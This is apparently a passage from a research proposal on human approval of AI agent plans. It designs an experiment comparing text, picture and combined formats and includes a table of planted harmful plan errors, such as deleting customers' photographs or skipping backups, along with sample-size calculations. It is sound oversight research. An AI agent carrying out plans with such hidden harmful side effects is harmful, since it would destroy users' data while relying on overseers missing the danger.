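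*AgentGUI* (2026) comes closer to testing how well people understand agents. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each recorded run, using two interfaces that contained the same kinds of information. The questions covered what the agent did overall, how long it spent on each part, which files it produced and what had gone wrong. Researchers could adapt these questions for proposed plans, but these runs had already finished.

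Studies of plans have mostly compared having a plan with not having one. In the robot experiment by Schroder and colleagues, 19 of the 35 participants said that seeing the basic movements helped them understand the plan, but this doesn't show whether a different format would have helped more. Microsoft has already added a plan mode to Copilot in Excel, and Kumar and colleagues report that their findings informed it.

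### How to test it

An experiment could compare plans shown as text, pictures or both. Researchers would recruit people who work in software and people who don't, then randomly assign people within each group to one of the three formats. Everyone would read a request, see the agent's plan, decide whether to approve it and answer questions about what the agent would do.

The plans should come from an agent working on many different requests, not from a few examples the researchers have polished. If everyone judged the same six harmful plans, the result might depend on something peculiar to those six. Software should also produce the pictures, because a designer's careful drawings would be better than what an overseer would normally see.

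The text and pictures need equal content. Ritchi and colleagues wrote their text by applying fixed rules to the flowcharts, then checked that readers of both versions identified about the same number of activities. Software could produce an agent's text and picture from a single record of the plan. The pictures would need short labels, because a drawing can't show a folder's exact name without words. People given both formats would see everything twice, so the researchers should record reading times and perhaps give the text group a second written version.

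Some tasks should be familiar to overseers and others new. *Dataset of evidence based instruction forms for human error reduction* similarly separates errors on actions people were doing for the first time from errors on actions they had already done. Its 93 participants followed images, text or an algorithm to land an aircraft in a flight simulator. If pictures helped overseers only with new tasks, that would suggest that the pictures supply missing background knowledge.

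About half the plans should be sound, so that researchers can tell better judgment from a greater willingness to refuse. The others should contain different kinds of error, because a format that exposes one kind may hide another.

| Planted error | Example in the website update | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effect | The plan deletes customers' photographs | Whether a picture of the result helps people foresee a loss |
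| Wrong argument | The plan copies the pages to the wrong folder | Whether pictures distract people from exact names |
| Missing step | The plan replaces the old pages without backing them up | Whether people notice something that no format displays |
| Dangerous branch | The plan deletes the largest files if the disk is full | Whether diagrams help people follow conditions |

A fifth kind of error, a contradiction between the text and the picture, can occur only in the group that sees both. The researchers should analyze plans with this error separately. Otherwise, only the combined format would be tested on this extra kind of error, which would make the comparison unfair.

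Researchers should ask the comprehension questions after participants have decided whether to approve the plan, so that the questions don't reveal the danger. They should start with an open question, such as "What will be different when the agent has finished?", before asking more specific ones. They should also ask whether each consequence is acceptable, so that they can distinguish someone who didn't foresee a deletion from someone who foresaw it and didn't mind.

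### How many people it would take

The experiment would have to be much larger than most studies of approval screens. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference as large as the one Hossain and colleagues observed between the log and the ledger, where people approved 32.5% and 24.2% of unsafe proposals. A common standard is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

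n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.325 and p₂ = 0.242, the part in square brackets is 0.403 and the squared difference is 0.0069, so n is about 459.

But one person's decisions are not independent. Someone who approves the first harmful plan may be a trusting or hurried person who will approve the next one too. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much of the variation in decisions comes from lasting differences between people. If each person judges m harmful plans, the researchers have to multiply the number of decisions by:

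1 + (m − 1)ρ

With six harmful plans per person and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. The experiment then needs about 689 decisions in each group, or 115 people. Comparing three formats would take 345 people. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per interface, so under the same assumptions their study had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot study would have to check, because it greatly affects the total.

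| Intraclass correlation | People needed per format |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 115 |
| 0.2 | 153 |
| 0.3 | 192 |

Giving each person 12 harmful plans instead of six would reduce the number of people needed from 115 to 81. But each person would also have to review 12 sound plans, and by the end their answers might reflect fatigue more than comprehension.

Comparing all three pairs of formats creates three chances of a false positive. A simple correction divides the 5% limit by three, which raises the number of people needed to about 153 per format. If pictures made only half as much difference as the ledger appeared to, the researchers would need about 480 people per format even without this correction.

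A study that measures comprehension scores may need fewer people than one that measures yes-or-no decisions, because a score contains more information. In studies of students' reading, graphics improved comprehension by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. If pictures improved comprehension of plans by the same amount, about 103 people per format would be enough to detect the difference.

Testing whether pictures help non-technical overseers more than technical ones would require the most participants. To detect an 8.3-point difference in benefit between the two groups, the researchers would need about 230 people per format in each group, or 1,380 in total.
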